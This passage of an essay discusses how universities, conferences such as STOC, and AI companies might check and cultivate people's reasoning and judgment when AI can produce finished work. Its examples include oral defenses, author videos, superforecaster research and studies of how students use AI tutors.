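Teachers can assign more ill-structured problems and have students argue about them in class, where they can't hand the argument over to a chatbot. Students then still meet disagreement and have to defend their views. This takes up teachers' time, because a discussion that works with 15 students does not work with 300. *What's Old Is New* (2026) reports that small-group tutorials, one way to provide such discussion, improved learning, but learning a course's content is again different from epistemic growth.

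A university could also keep AI out of certain courses until students had some practice at judging disputes. The first year would be the obvious time, because the Critical Reasoning Assessment results suggest that much of the growth happens then. But students would lose whatever AI could have taught them that year, and the rule would be hard to enforce outside the classroom. Fischer and colleagues' result also suggests that students who have to wait may learn less.

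Tests taken without AI at least show what students can do alone. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) describes a study by Hausman and colleagues of roughly 36,000 students at an Israeli university. After ChatGPT appeared, grades in courses assessed mostly by take-home work rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100, relative to the same students' grades in other courses. Hausman and colleagues attribute this to AI replacing students' effort, not to greater skill. A supervised exam removes the advantage of using AI and gives students a reason to practice during the term.

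Many supervised exams reward memorizing the textbook, so a student can do well on them while remaining a dualist, someone who thinks every question has one right answer that authorities know. Teachers who want an exam to encourage epistemic growth would have to give students an unfamiliar dispute and ask which side has the better case. They would then have to grade the students' reasons, which takes longer than checking answers.

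An oral defense tests those reasons more directly. A teacher could borrow the follow-up questions from the reflective judgment interview and ask the student who wrote about rent control how experts can disagree about it, or whether one of the views is better. A student who had copied a balanced essay would probably struggle by the second or third question. In a class of 200, 15-minute defenses would take 50 hours per assignment. Calling in 20 students at random would take five hours and still give everyone a reason to prepare, but only those 20 would get the practice and feedback.

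### Institutions that check understanding

Theoretical computer scientists have started to check whether researchers understand work that AI helped them produce. STOC, a leading conference in the field, has new rules for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that authors can now solve important open problems without understanding them. Such authors might be unable to say why they chose the problem or what should come next.

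STOC therefore requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare their slides, but an author must give the talk and show their own understanding of the results. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. The conference received 1,665 submissions. If its 99 program committee members split the videos equally, with one member watching each video, each member would spend roughly six to eight hours watching.

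A recording is a weaker test than a conversation because nobody can interrupt with a question. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, much as a student can learn to say that the evidence is mixed. For a stricter check, a hiring committee could choose a few of a candidate's papers and question the candidate about them in depth. Judging candidates only on those papers would also reduce the reward for producing many papers with AI.

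Someone could explain a proof perfectly and still believe that immigration policy is all a matter of opinion, because explaining a proof is a different skill from judging a dispute. Explaining why a problem is worth solving is closer to judging a dispute, since informed people disagree about that. STOC's rule is useful mainly as an example of how universities and employers could assess a person's reasoning when they can no longer infer it from finished work. The rule is new, so nobody knows yet whether it changes how people do research.

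### Choosing and training evaluators

AI companies could look for people who already judge well instead of changing how people are educated. Irving and Askell hoped that some people would turn out to be "superjudges", unusually good at judging debates on many subjects. They based the idea on superforecasters, the most accurate participants in the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped run in the 2010s. The best forecasters in one year mostly stayed well ahead the next, so their success was not just luck.

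The project also found that a course on reasoning about probabilities made forecasters more accurate. The course took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened in the past. Over four years, forecasters randomly assigned to take it had accuracy scores 6 to 11 percent better than those of untrained forecasters.

Forecasts are in some ways a good model for disputed questions. Informed people disagree about whether a government will fall within a year, and nobody can look up the answer. But when the year ends, everybody finds out who was right. An evaluator comparing two answers on immigration policy may never find out which was right, so she lacks the feedback that lets forecasters improve and lets researchers identify the best forecasters.

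Companies could still test judges on questions with known answers by mixing in AI answers they know are wrong, but they would need many of these to measure a judge's accuracy precisely. If a judge catches about 70 percent of 25 planted errors, her true rate could easily be 18 percentage points higher or lower. If a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, she would have to judge 100 answers to see 25 errors, which would take about 33 hours at 20 minutes each. The test would also favor people who know the subject, and it wouldn't show much about how they reason when there is no answer key. Companies could add a short interview about a real dispute if they could find people qualified to score the replies.

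Training evaluators would be more attractive if it could change their epistemic assumptions, but an hour or a week is probably too short for that. The youngest cohort in King and Kitchener's ten-year study gained only about a third of a stage per year during its fastest growth. Klopp and colleagues produced a shift toward multiplicity with a single text, but it may not have lasted. A person can learn to check how often similar events happen and still think that one opinion is as good as another on questions no outcome will ever settle. The forecasting project did not measure stage, so its results are evidence only about habits and accuracy.

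Good habits may be enough for some evaluation work. Companies could also support people while they judge, since Kitchener and her colleagues found in 1993 that people reason at a higher level when given good examples and questions. Before each verdict, a rating website could prompt evaluators for the strongest evidence against the answer they prefer. This might bring an evaluator's judgments closer to her optimal level even if her functional level never changed. It would also make each verdict slower and more expensive, and it might not work, since the checklists that Recchia and colleagues gave to freelancers did not improve their accuracy.

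### Will people choose the harder tool?

The biggest doubt about all the voluntary remedies is that people will use the easy tool if they can. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for keen students who wanted a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way." In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically shortly after an exercise page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. LA School Report described another AI tutoring program in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

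Teachers may take the easy option too. At the University of Maryland, few instructors switched the assistant from its default setting to the mode that would have guided students toward answers.

Other evidence suggests that students will accept a demanding tool in the right setting. In Sierra Leone, they sought direct answers in only 5 percent of conversations, and several classes used Gemini for many more hours than the researchers had asked. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI math tutor that about 6,000 Arizona middle schoolers could use on problems their teachers assigned. Half solved at least two problems a week with it, whereas only about 5 percent of students typically use educational software as its makers recommend. But two problems a week is not much, and just 6 percent used Goblins for half an hour or more each week. About half of the physics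 students surveyed by Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar also said they wanted hints before an answer, though saying so on a questionnaire takes no effort.

In most of the successes, a teacher chose the work or set aside class time for it, so they are weak evidence about what students will do at home, where an ordinary chatbot will write the whole essay. Stricter design by one company would not help much, since a student who dislikes being questioned can switch to a competitor's product.

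Contrastive explanations avoid much of this problem because people don't have to do extra work, and Buçinca and colleagues' participants preferred the version that did not make them decide first. But with that version, people also don't practice defending their own views, and that practice may matter most for epistemic growth. A university that wants students to get this practice will probably have to require it in supervised courses and pay for enough teachers to listen.
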